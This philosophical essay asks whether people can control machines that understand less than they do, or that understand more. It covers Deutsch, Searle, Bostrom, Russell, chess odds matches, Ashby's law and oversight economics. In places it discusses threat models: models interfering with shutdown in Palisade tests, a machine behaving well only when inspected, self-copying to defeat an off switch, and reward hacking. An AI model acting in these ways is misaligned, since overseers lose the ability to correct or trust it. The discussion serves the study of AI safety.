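The wheel experiment seems to contradict Deutsch's claim that people can't imitate new and complex behaviour without understanding what its parts are for. He accepts that animals and people have inborn ways of copying simple actions, but thinks these are too limited for anything as complicated as making clothes or fires.

The experiment doesn't refute Deutsch. To copy a wheel, a student only had to put four weights in the right places, and everyone knew the weights were there to change the speed. Deutsch is talking about what a step is for, while the test with pairs of wheels was about why it works. Someone who makes a fire may know that dry grass is there to catch the spark without knowing anything about oxygen.

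Other evidence is harder for him to explain. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and small children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstration included a useless step, poking a stick into a hole that led nowhere. When the box was transparent, so the step could be seen to do nothing, the chimpanzees usually left it out, while the children usually copied it.

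Copying steps that seem useless can save lives. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter cassava, a root that can release cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, then leave the solid part for two days before baking it. Boiling would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, so a cook who judged by those results would probably drop the extra days of work. Copying her mother's method is safer, because the shortcut might slowly poison her family over many years.

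Deutsch could reply that the children and the cooks do have an explanation: the step must be there for a reason. That would save his claim but make it much weaker, because understanding should carry over to new cases, and "there must be a reason" doesn't help a cook with a different poisonous plant. So people can pass on a complicated technique while understanding very little about it.

### Power before physics

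Darwin credited Alfred Russel Wallace, who also discovered natural selection, with the observation that people do much of their intelligent work by imitation and not by reason. Darwin added that people can't make a canoe or a stone hatchet at the first attempt, the way a beaver can make a dam, so they have to learn through practice what others already know. He thought people had become the most dominant animals on earth because of their social habits and their bodies as well as their intellect.

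The dates are also evidence against step 3 of the argument. People were keeping dogs at least 14,000 years ago, and sheep, goats and cattle by about 10,000 years ago. Newton published his laws of motion in 1687, and nobody knew what a gene was until the twentieth century. Early herders could change a whole species by breeding from the tamest animals and eating the others. This was control in the full sense, because the herders brought the animals to a state they wanted and kept them there.

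Humans also gained the power to destroy other species early. Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand around 1300, without metal tools or writing. Within about two centuries they had wiped out the moa, flightless birds that could weigh over 200 kilograms. The settlers presumably didn't want to run out of moa, so they drove the birds extinct without having control over them.

Deutsch's own account of prehistory agrees with this. He thinks the culture of early people was crude and full of dangerous errors, yet good enough to make them top predators. He also thinks human brains evolved because preserving cultural knowledge was useful, since for most of prehistory there was almost no innovation to benefit from.

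A defender of the argument can answer that early people had an everyday understanding of physics, if not a scientific one. A hunter knows that a heavier spear hits harder. If Penn and colleagues are right, other animals lack this kind of understanding, and quite possibly culture could not have begun to accumulate without it. But this explains at most why people could start. A hunter of 40,000 years ago and a farmer of 4,000 years ago probably had much the same ability to understand causes. The farmer had far more power because thousands of people before her had each added something to the culture, and none of them needed to understand the whole.

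### Technology that depends on theory

People could improve a bow by trial and error, but modern technology seems to require more than that. Hardly anyone believes trial and error could have produced a nuclear power station.

People can easily exaggerate how much recent technology depends on theory, though. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before physicists worked out the theory of heat engines. Edward Jenner vaccinated a boy against smallpox in 1796, when nobody knew that viruses existed. Satellite navigation is a favourite example of applied relativity. The satellites' clocks gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, and light travels 11 kilometres in that time, so the system has to correct for the gain. Einstein's theory predicts the figure, but engineers who had never heard of Einstein could have measured the drift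 and corrected for it.

The nuclear reactor is a better example, because trial and error works only if a slightly better design gives a slightly better result. In a reactor, each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split others. If each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, then a thousand neutrons become

1,000 × kⁿ

after n generations. With k at 0.9, only about 5 are left after 50 generations. With k at 1.001, there are more than 20 million after 10,000 generations. Below the threshold, a pile of uranium and graphite gives almost no heat, however close it is. Someone who improved such piles by feeling how warm they were would have had nothing to go on.

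Enrico Fermi's team built a series of smaller piles before it built the first working reactor in Chicago in 1942. But the team knew from theory that it should count neutrons, and how to calculate from the counts how large the final pile had to be. Explanation let people build something that no series of small successes would have led to, as Deutsch says it can.

So the reply is right about some of the most powerful technology people have, but a person can have the power it gives without understanding it. Fermi's colleagues had to understand neutrons, but the operators of a power station can follow procedures that other people wrote, and a general can order the use of a weapon whose physics he couldn't explain. Once someone has turned a theory into a design and a set of instructions, anyone who can follow the instructions can use it, and that could include a machine.

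## If the difference is one of kind, is control safe?

Suppose that only people can create explanations, so they differ in kind from today's machines. The machines' lack of understanding may not last, though it may seem as reassuring as their lack of will was to Samuel. Machines might never understand anything, however capable they become. Or somebody might write the program that Deutsch thinks is missing, and a machine would then be a universal explainer too.

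### Harm without understanding

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the virus that causes it understands nothing. Computer worms also do harm without understanding anything. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program of only 376 bytes, began copying itself between computers that ran Microsoft's database software. At first the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached most of the roughly 75,000 it could infect. Cash machines stopped working and airlines cancelled flights.

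Machines can also win contests without understanding them. If Deutsch is right, a chess engine doesn't understand what a king is, yet it beats every grandmaster.

Searle still thought people had nothing to fear. In a 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he argued roughly as follows:

1. The danger is supposed to be that superintelligent computers will want to destroy us.
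2. Nothing can want anything unless it is conscious.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. So the danger is not real.

Step 1 describes only one of the dangers. The computer scientist Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, replies that a machine's behaviour is what matters, whether or not it has malice. For example, a computer that seeks people's approval might get it by changing the people. He adds that companies and countries may be careless with such machines under competitive pressure. Searle himself found it easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill every human they recognise (quoted in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence*). His argument is about who would be to blame for the deaths, and it gives no reason to expect fewer of them.

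### When something unexpected happens

Deutsch offers a better reason to feel safe. He thinks that forcing a mind to pursue a single purpose makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. He is talking about people and AGIs, but the point should apply even more strongly to a machine with no creativity. If people lost control of such a machine, they could put it in a situation its training hadn't covered, and it would fail.

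This has happened in the game of Go. By 2022 the program KataGo was stronger than any human player. Researchers then trained another program to look for its weaknesses, and over more than a million games it found one. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring, which KataGo kept treating as safe. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. KataGo's developers trained it to resist the trick, but in 2024 researchers reported that variations still worked.

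The example supports Deutsch, because a person who understood why surrounded stones are in danger would have seen the threat. But the researchers had their own copy of KataGo and could lose any number of games while looking for a weakness. People might get only one attempt against a machine that was running a power grid.

Things that understand nothing can also get past unexpected obstacles if there are enough of them. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus, which at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within about ten years, milder strains had spread and the rabbits had begun to inherit resistance. A program running in thousands of slightly different copies might survive people's countermeasures in the same way.

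A failure can also be what people fear. Little harm comes from a chess engine losing a game, but an autopilot that fails may crash the plane.

Even when a machine's failure would help people, they need time to notice the problem and the means to act. If the damage doubles every d hours, and people take t hours to respond, it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d)

If cases of a disease double every three days, a three-week delay lets them grow 128-fold. The Slammer worm grew that much in about a minute. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier that could have stopped it, but once the worm was spreading, people had no time to install the patch. Smallpox spread slowly enough to give people time to act, but for most of history they had no way to stop it. Even after Jenner's first vaccination, it took 181 years to reach the last natural case.

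To be able to act, people must also be able to manage without the machine. A hospital that keeps all its records in one system can't simply turn it off. The machine may also interfere with being shut down. In Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, cites tests by Palisade Research in which some models interfered with the mechanism for switching them off, in as many as 97% of cases, although the researchers had expressly told them to leave it alone. A model can do this without understanding what being shut down means, just as a virus can become resistant to a drug without understanding medicine.

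### If a machine becomes a person

Now suppose that a machine does become a universal explainer. Deutsch argues:

1. Anything that can create explanations is a person.
2. Making a person unable to choose its own goals is slavery, and a slave is entitled to rebel.
3. Sooner or later some enslaved AGIs would rebel, as human slaves have done.
4. People who belong to an open society have no inherent tendency to violence.
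5. So the way to stay safe is to give AGIs full human rights and the same place in our culture as everyone else.

Deutsch expects some AGIs to be criminals, as some people are. Dennett argued that nobody could punish an AGI effectively, because it could restore itself from a backup. Deutsch replies that the AGI would have to share its hardware with any running copy. Courts could also fine an AGI, reducing its access to physical resources. He adds that the law already has ways of dealing with gangsters who send others to commit their crimes and take the blame.

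These answers are sensible for an AGI about as powerful as a rich criminal. But courts can collect fines only because the state is stronger than the people it fines. Copying an AGI may also take much less time than raising a child, which takes nearly two decades. In an open society every adult normally has a vote, so an AGI that made a million copies of itself might gain a million votes. Suleyman quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who expects that within a few years of the first artificial beings whose welfare matters morally, their combined interests would outweigh those of all humans. Suleyman thinks that giving rights to systems far more intelligent than people is "a recipe for disaster", because they would compete with us for computing power and demand ever more autonomy.

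The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agrees with Deutsch about the ethics but is less confident about safety. He told the Young Journalists Club, an Iranian news agency, that installing values in someone at the press of a button would be brainwashing, and that an AI person could have a right to revolt. He accepts that giving them such rights might make humans less safe, and his solution is not to build AI persons.

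Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects that the argument from Deutsch's side would also apply to parents. In the comments on his blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (Häggström, 2022), he points out that parents try to give their children good values too, and nobody calls the children slaves. Schwitzgebel answers that children can criticise what their parents teach them and end up with different values. On his view, an AGI's makers could teach it values as long as they left it able to reject them.

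Leaving an AGI that freedom also makes it hard to guarantee safety. Deutsch himself says that nobody could prove in advance what an AGI will never think. And step 3 is less certain than it looks, because an AGI, unlike Wiener's Greek slaves, need not start out with aims different from its masters'. One designed to enjoy serving people might never rebel. Making it would then not be dangerous, though Deutsch and Schwitzgebel could still be right that it would be wrong.

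### A mind with other aims

Deutsch sees no reason why an AGI that grew up among decent people would usually become an enemy of civilisation. Bostrom (2012) gives a reason for doubt in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

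Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why such a machine might keep a silly goal even after questioning it. Imagine a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible and wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead. It can only compare the two goals by asking which would lead to more paperclips. That is usually the goal it already has, so it would usually keep it.

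In some odd cases, a machine would change its own goal. Häggström imagines a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. A stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts an ecological goal instead, and promises it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The first machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

Deutsch would say that this machine isn't a universal explainer, because an explainer treats its objectives as ideas it can criticise and improve. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a very intelligent machine couldn't do that. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips had never been its real goal. He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal, which is the point in dispute.

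So the orthogonality thesis doesn't refute Deutsch. But a mind that can change its goals could change them to something even worse for people, so his optimism also requires some reason for its goals to move towards ours.

### Do better explanations bring better ethics?

Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, may provide that reason. Deutsch is a moral realist who thinks ethics, like physics, makes progress through better explanations. On this view, a machine that understood the world much better than we do should also better understand why murder is wrong.

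Häggström points out that moral realism isn't enough by itself. An intelligent machine would also have to be able to discover the moral truth, and knowing it would have to make the machine act on it. Internalism is the claim that moral judgements motivate whoever makes them. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, by the philosopher Dung, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The true figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. A survey can't settle who is right, but this one suggests that nobody should rely on this argument for safety.

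Dung adds that even internalism wouldn't protect anyone. Suppose a machine writes excellent papers on ethics, says that killing is wrong and then kills people. A strict internalist would say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, because it had no motive to avoid it, but that description wouldn't change what the machine does.

Morality might not favour humans, either. Häggström recalls a possibility from Bostrom's book that if pleasure were all that mattered, a perfectly moral machine would rearrange matter to produce as much pleasure per kilogram as possible, and human brains would be an inefficient use of that matter. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion or so galaxies are used to maximise pleasure.

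History provides weak evidence on both sides. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* lists brilliant people who did evil, including Shirō Ishii, the microbiologist who ran Japan's wartime programme of experiments on prisoners. Dung, however, mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis. But all these people had human brains and grew up in human families, so they tell us little about a mind with neither.

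Existing AI partly supports Bostrom. Engineers can train a program to become very good at scoring points even when the points are awarded for something useless. Dung cites a program that moved in circles indefinitely to collect rewards instead of playing the game properly. Deutsch can fairly reply that no such program is an explainer.

People may also be too ready to believe that intelligence brings morality. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine studies with 3,895 participants. In some, participants who read that a breakthrough had made an AI much more intelligent rated it as more moral, but also more dangerous. Myers and Everett accept that today's more capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, which a developer could leave out.

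### A thousand times faster

If nobody can be sure that an AGI will share our aims, it matters whether people could keep up with it. Deutsch concludes in *The Beginning of Infinity* that humans and AIs will always be equal "in every important sense". He argues from universality that an AGI could be ahead only in speed and memory, and he thinks technology can equalise both.

A year has about 8,766 hours, so a machine that thought 1,000 times as fast as a person would do a year's thinking in

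8,766 / 1,000 ≈ 8.8 hours

If the machine started at nine in the morning, it would finish before six in the evening. If a government took a week to agree on a response, the machine would have the equivalent of 19 years to prepare for it.

People can't speed up their own brains that much. Nothing anyone knows of could make a nerve cell fire in a millionth of a second instead of a thousandth. They can pass some of their thinking to fast computers, as they already do, but the part they keep soon holds them back. If computers do a fraction p of the work 1,000 times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

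1 / ((1 − p) + p/1,000)

When computers do 90% of the work, people finish about 10 times as fast. At 99%, they finish about 91 times as fast. To get close to 1,000 times as fast, people would have to hand over nearly everything, and then it would be unclear whether they were still the ones thinking.

Another possibility is to copy a human mind onto a computer. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram is a long way from a working copy. Nothing in physics seems to rule out a working copy of a human mind, so Deutsch may be right in the long run.

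An AGI would run on a computer from the start, and its owner could move it to a faster one in an afternoon, but people would have to wait for a new technology to speed up their own thinking. If that technology arrived five years after the AGI, a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than people would already have had the equivalent of 5,000 years to think. The AGI might help develop the technology, but people would then depend on the AGI to help them keep up with it.

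Häggström similarly objects that even if people are universal explainers, they have many shortcomings now, which robots with superior weapons could exploit. If universality made people equal in every way that matters, he says, it would also prove that he couldn't lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen. One of his readers objects that Deutsch never claimed that universality makes people safe from robots. That is true, but equality "in every important sense" ought to include being able to defend oneself.

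Fast thinking also has limits. A vaccine trial takes months however quickly anyone thinks about the results, and a factory takes time to build. Another critic, whom a reader quotes to Häggström, compares a mind that is 1,000 times as fast to 1,000 people. The comparison is reasonable for work that people can divide among themselves, and the world already has millions of researchers. But when each step depends on the one before, a thousand people may be hardly faster than one. The comparison also covers only one machine, and there could be many copies of it.

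### The cost of being wrong

A difference in kind will keep people safe only if it exists and is enough to protect them. Someone who is 95% sure that it exists, and 90% sure that it would protect people if it did, should be only about 86% sure that people are safe for that reason.

To see whether precautions would still be worthwhile, suppose that they cost 1 unit, that being wrong costs 100 units without them, and that they halve that loss. For someone whose confidence in being safe is s, the expected costs are

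without precautions: 100 × (1 − s)

with precautions: 1 + 50 × (1 − s)

The table is only an illustration, because all the numbers are invented.

| Confidence that the difference keeps people safe | Expected cost without precautions | Expected cost with precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 26 |
| 86% | 14 | 8 |
| 98% | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.5 |

On these numbers, precautions are worthwhile for anyone less than 98% sure. Häggström reasons similarly that moral realism might make a superintelligent machine good, and that this possibility lowers the risk but not to zero. He puts the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at around 10%.

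This kind of reasoning can go too far, because a large enough loss would seem to justify any precaution, however unlikely the danger. Häggström says explicitly that he isn't relying on tiny probabilities. The argument here doesn't need them either, since the doubts about Searle's premises and about moral realism are substantial.

Some precautions also do more harm than others. Limiting which computers a chess engine can reach wrongs nobody. But if Deutsch is right, confining an AGI's thoughts would wrong a person and might provoke the revolt it was meant to prevent. If that raised the harm from 1 unit to 10, precautions would be worthwhile only for someone less than 80% sure of being safe. Schwitzgebel's precaution of not building such a machine avoids enslaving anyone, but people would lose whatever the machine might have discovered.

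## If the difference is one of degree, how does control depend on the gap?

If machines have the same abilities as people and are only behind in some of them, they could overtake us. Many people have concluded that machines would then end up in charge.

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), Turing expected machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" soon after they began to think, because they would never die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, and referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which people destroy their more advanced machines after a professor convinces them that machines are evolving and will replace humans.

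In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) described how the gap might widen. He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

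His reasoning doesn't show how far the explosion would go. If the first redesign added 10 points on some scale and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never reach 20.

Good thought that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. He thought people would never have to invent anything else, as long as the machine was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. An article in Gizmodo points out that people who quote him often leave out this condition. The condition is hard to meet, because a machine that honestly tells people how to control it is already largely under control.

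### The gorilla problem

Neither Turing nor Good explained why the more intelligent side should end up in charge. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, supplied the missing premise:

1. People have power over the world and over other species because they are intelligent.
2. People will build machines that are more intelligent than they are.
3. So people will have to keep power, for ever, over things more powerful than themselves.

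Russell calls this the gorilla problem. In *Human Compatible*, he writes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to people, and that gorillas now have essentially no future "beyond that which we [humans] deign to allow" (quoted in a Cato Institute review of the book).

Step 1 is only partly right, since human power over other species grew mostly through shared culture, while human brains stayed much the same. Gorillas also had no say in what people would be like. The Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence*, a summary of Bostrom's book, uses the same comparison but adds that "we get to make the first move". Step 3 describes a problem people will face but doesn't predict that they will fail to solve it.

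Russell doesn't think intelligence is a single quantity. A search engine has an excellent memory but can't plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. He therefore doesn't expect machines to overtake people at a single moment. A machine could be far ahead of people in one ability that matters for control and behind them in another.

### Speed, number and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, though it may be no faster than they are.

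Speed is the easiest difference to measure. A machine that thinks a thousand times as fast as people would have the equivalent of years to prepare for a decision that takes a government a week.

The effect of numbers is harder to assess, because a thousand researchers don't make a thousand times as many discoveries as one. In the discussion below the guide, Phil Goetz estimated from four lists of important advances that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientists probably grew about as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed. Goetz blamed poor organisation, since no one can keep up with what everyone else has found.

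Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One of them had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments, which led to a Nobel Prize, took little more than laying graphene on a surface and attaching wires. Later, researchers who wanted to publish might have to stack two sheets with a layer of boron nitride between them, keep everything perfectly clean, and then destroy the surface underneath. If Goetz is right, a million copies of a machine that could share memories might do much better than a million scientists, but the copies would also find the remaining discoveries hard if the easy ones are gone.

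Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, define the third form as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", which sounds like a difference in kind. Yet Bostrom thinks any of the three forms could eventually produce the other two. A fast mind, for example, could use its extra time to design a better one. If he is right, the gap is one of degree, because more speed or more minds could close it.

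### Is there anything above a universal learner?

Some people think the idea of a mind far above ours is confused. The opening argument in one online debate, which was close to Deutsch's, was that brains became universal learners somewhere between honeybees and humans, and that there is no higher level to reach. On this view, a superintelligence would be like a very clever person with a faster brain and a larger memory.

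Most of those who replied accepted some of this but denied that it was reassuring. One compared a medieval lord with an enemy who knows how to make gunpowder. Their brains are equally good and the lord could learn the recipe in an afternoon, but he will lose his castle if his enemy learns it first. Another pointed out that each person knows only a few subjects and works on one thing at a time, while a machine might know every subject and work on millions of things at once.

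A third reply was about mistakes. If someone gets each step of a plan wrong 5% of the time, a plan with 100 steps works with probability

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

With an error rate of 0.000001%, the same plan works 99.9999% of the time. Both planners can do every step, but only one can rely on long plans. The calculation exaggerates the gap, because people notice and correct many of their mistakes before going on, but it shows how a difference in reliability can become a difference in what someone can attempt.

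The person who began the debate could have made a good argument that extra speed alone helps a machine less and less, because in many problems the number of possibilities multiplies with every step ahead. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking *n* turns ahead by brute force means examining about 35ⁿ lines of play. A computer that is 1,000 times as fast can look less than two turns further in the same time. But strong players ignore hopeless lines, and a machine that was better at this could look much further ahead without being any faster.

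There is also little reason to think that people are near the top of the scale. They built civilisations within a few thousand years of starting to farm, which is almost no time in evolution. In a passage quoted on organism.earth, Bostrom infers that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He can't know that a less intelligent species couldn't have done it, but there is no reason to expect natural selection to have stopped at the highest possible intelligence.

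### What a lead is worth in chess

Chess players can measure how much a lead in ability matters. The Elo rating system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a number based on past results. If the stronger player's rating is higher by D, the weaker player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score |
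|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

No point on this scale marks a change in kind. The weaker player knows the same rules and can make the same moves, but a large enough difference in degree leaves him almost no chance of winning.

The formula assumes that both players start with the same pieces. Games at odds, in which the stronger side gives up a piece before the first move, are a better comparison, because people who want to stay in control of machines would start with far more than the machines have. Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, has special versions for such games, including one that, according to The Spectator Australia, its developers tuned to start without a knight. By the usual count, a knight is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

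Results at knight odds, where the engine starts without one of its knights, changed quickly. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), an earlier program, Komodo Dragon, scored only 7 points out of 21 in three matches against grandmasters. The new version of Leela then scored 15 out of 18 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Awonder Liang also lost his match to Leela. He was rated 2687, which made him the strongest player known to have accepted knight odds from an engine, according to *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*.

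| Grandmaster | Head start | Time for each player | Grandmaster's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenderman | Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 3 out of 18 |
| Liang | Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 2 out of 10 |
| Liang | Knight | Longer | 2½ out of 4 |
| Nakamura | Knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | 2 out of 16 |
| Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 4½ out of 14 |

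Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, played the chess program Leela with an extra knight and scored what the Elo formula predicts for a player 340 points weaker than his opponent. With an extra rook, the gap was about 130 points, so the larger head start was worth roughly 210 points to him. That estimate is rough because, as Kaufman notes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, the program had better hardware for the rook match and Nakamura had White in eight of the games.

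Time matters as well as material. Liang didn't win any of his ten fastest games, but he won one and drew three of the others. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) concluded that even strong players need longer games to stay competitive, and announced a match of eight slow ones. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, reproduces a report that Benjamin was leading 4–3 before the last game, so he could no longer lose the match. A few games prove little, but these fit Wiener's point about delay, because an advantage is worth more to someone who has time to work out how to use it.

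It's also easy to misjudge how large an advantage is enough. For decades, hardly anyone doubted that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer in a slow game. In November 2025, 19 strong players met the odds programs in Jerusalem, mostly with an extra rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) concluded that a win for the master was no longer guaranteed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a larger handicap, in which the program gives up its queen for a knight. The organiser offered $300 to the first titled player with a blitz rating above 2500 who could score more than half in 30 games in a row.

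Still, skill can't make up for every disadvantage. Anyone who has learned to checkmate with a king and queen can beat the best chess program if it has only its king. People now own all the power stations, factories and data centres, which is a much bigger advantage than an extra rook. But a chess player can't persuade his opponent to hand over a queen in return for good advice, whereas people may well give machines more resources because the machines use them so well.

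### How many responses a controller needs

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, stated a more general relation in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He called the number of different states something can be in its variety. One can measure variety in bits, where *n* states amount to log₂ *n* bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of states. His law of requisite variety is

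variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Suppose a machine moves a pointer from 0 to any of the 64 positions on a dial, numbered 0 to 63. That is 6 bits of disturbance. A person sees where it stopped and tries to return it to 0, but she can turn it back only 0 to 7 places. That gives her 8 responses, or 3 bits. Her best strategy is to turn the pointer back to the nearest multiple of 8 at or below it. If it stops at 13, she turns it back 5 places to 8. The pointer then ends at one of 8 positions, which is 6 − 3 = 3 bits, and it ends at 0 only if the machine moved it 7 places or fewer. To return it to 0 every time, she needs 64 responses.

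If a machine can cause trouble in more ways than people can respond to, they can't prevent all of it. But people don't always need one exact outcome. If any position below 32 will do, the person at the dial only has to choose between leaving the pointer alone and turning it back 32 places, which takes 1 bit instead of 6. Similarly, keeping a machine from killing anyone is easier than getting it to run a hospital perfectly.

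The law also assumes that each response leaves different disturbances with different outcomes. Turning the pointer back 5 places does this, because 13 becomes 8 and 14 becomes 9. A working off switch doesn't, because it stops the machine whatever the machine was about to do, so a simple device can control a complicated one. Similarly, a prison doesn't need a separate answer to every escape plan, because one good wall stops most of them.

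A more capable machine may find ways to make the condition hold again. If it has copied itself to other computers, switching off the first one has different results depending on where the copies are. People would then need a response for each place, and Ashby's law would apply again. They can also reduce the machine's variety by restricting the actions it can take, or increase their own by using other machines to help them respond.

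### What a controller has to know

Having enough responses doesn't help someone who can't tell which one to choose. In 1970, Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant published a theorem about this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The title makes it sound as if they proved that no one can control what they don't understand.

What they proved is more modest. They counted a regulator as good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimises the entropy

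H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum covers all the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. They then showed that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state of the system.

For example, suppose half of all evenings are cold and half are mild. A controller leaves the boiler off on mild evenings, and the house is comfortable. On cold evenings it tosses a coin to decide whether to switch the boiler on. The house is then comfortable on 75% of evenings and chilly on 25%, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. If the controller always switches the boiler on when it's cold, the house is always comfortable and the entropy is zero, so the coin toss only added uncertainty.

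The "model" in the title is only this rule that links states to responses. A thermostat has one, and so does a guard who locks the door at six every evening whatever the prisoners are doing. The theorem therefore doesn't require a controller to have an explanation of the system. It doesn't require good results in the ordinary sense either, since a controller that froze the house every night would also have an entropy of zero.

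But the theorem assumes that the regulator can respond differently to any two states of the system. An inspector who sees the same green light whether a machine is safe or dangerous can't do that, however many buttons he has. He needs to be able to tell apart the cases that call for different responses, though he doesn't need to know everything the machine knows. A more capable machine could make those cases harder to tell apart by behaving well whenever it is inspected.

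### Governing those who know more

People often control others who know more than they do. Shareholders dismiss executives who understand the business far better, patients refuse operations that surgeons recommend, and ministers give orders to generals. Economists call the person who delegates work the principal and the person who does it the agent.

Principals rely on audits, second opinions, competition and punishment. Suppose a manager could steal £10,000. If auditors would catch her one time in five, the theft isn't worthwhile when the penalty is more than

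£10,000 / 0.2 = £50,000

The shareholders don't need to know how to do her job. But if she became so much better at hiding theft that the auditors caught her only one time in a hundred, the penalty would have to exceed £1 million to deter her, and she may not have that much. Deterrence depends on how well the auditors keep up with her and on how much she has to lose.

People who oversee other people have advantages that they might not have when overseeing machines. An auditor is usually about as clever as the manager being audited, and the manager needs a salary, fears prison and can't copy herself. People could also use machines to audit machines. If two machine auditors each miss 10% of thefts, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same theft only 1% of the time. But if they are copies of the same program, they may miss exactly the same thefts, in which case the second adds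 nothing.

Russell would rather change what the machine is trying to do. He proposes building machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are, which gives them a reason to let people stop them. Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth 10 to people if they want it and −20 if they don't, and it estimates a 60% chance that they do. These numbers are invented, but they show how the idea works:

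- acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- doing nothing is worth 0
- asking someone who always knows what people want is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6

So the machine asks. If the person answers wrongly one time in ten, asking is still worth 4.6. But if the machine becomes 99% sure that people want the action, acting at once is worth 9.7 and asking the same person only about 8.9, so it stops asking. Little is lost if its confidence is justified, but if it's mistaken, people have lost the chance to correct it when they needed to. The machine has less reason to defer as its judgement improves relative to theirs, or as it comes to believe that its judgement has improved.

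### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that the whole argument concentrates on the wrong quantity. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings, and which people have gained through technology and not through better brains. Their argument is roughly:

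1. A machine can do serious harm only if it has power.
2. Intelligence doesn't give a machine power by itself.
3. People can decide how much power to give their machines.
4. So people can use very capable machines and stay in control.

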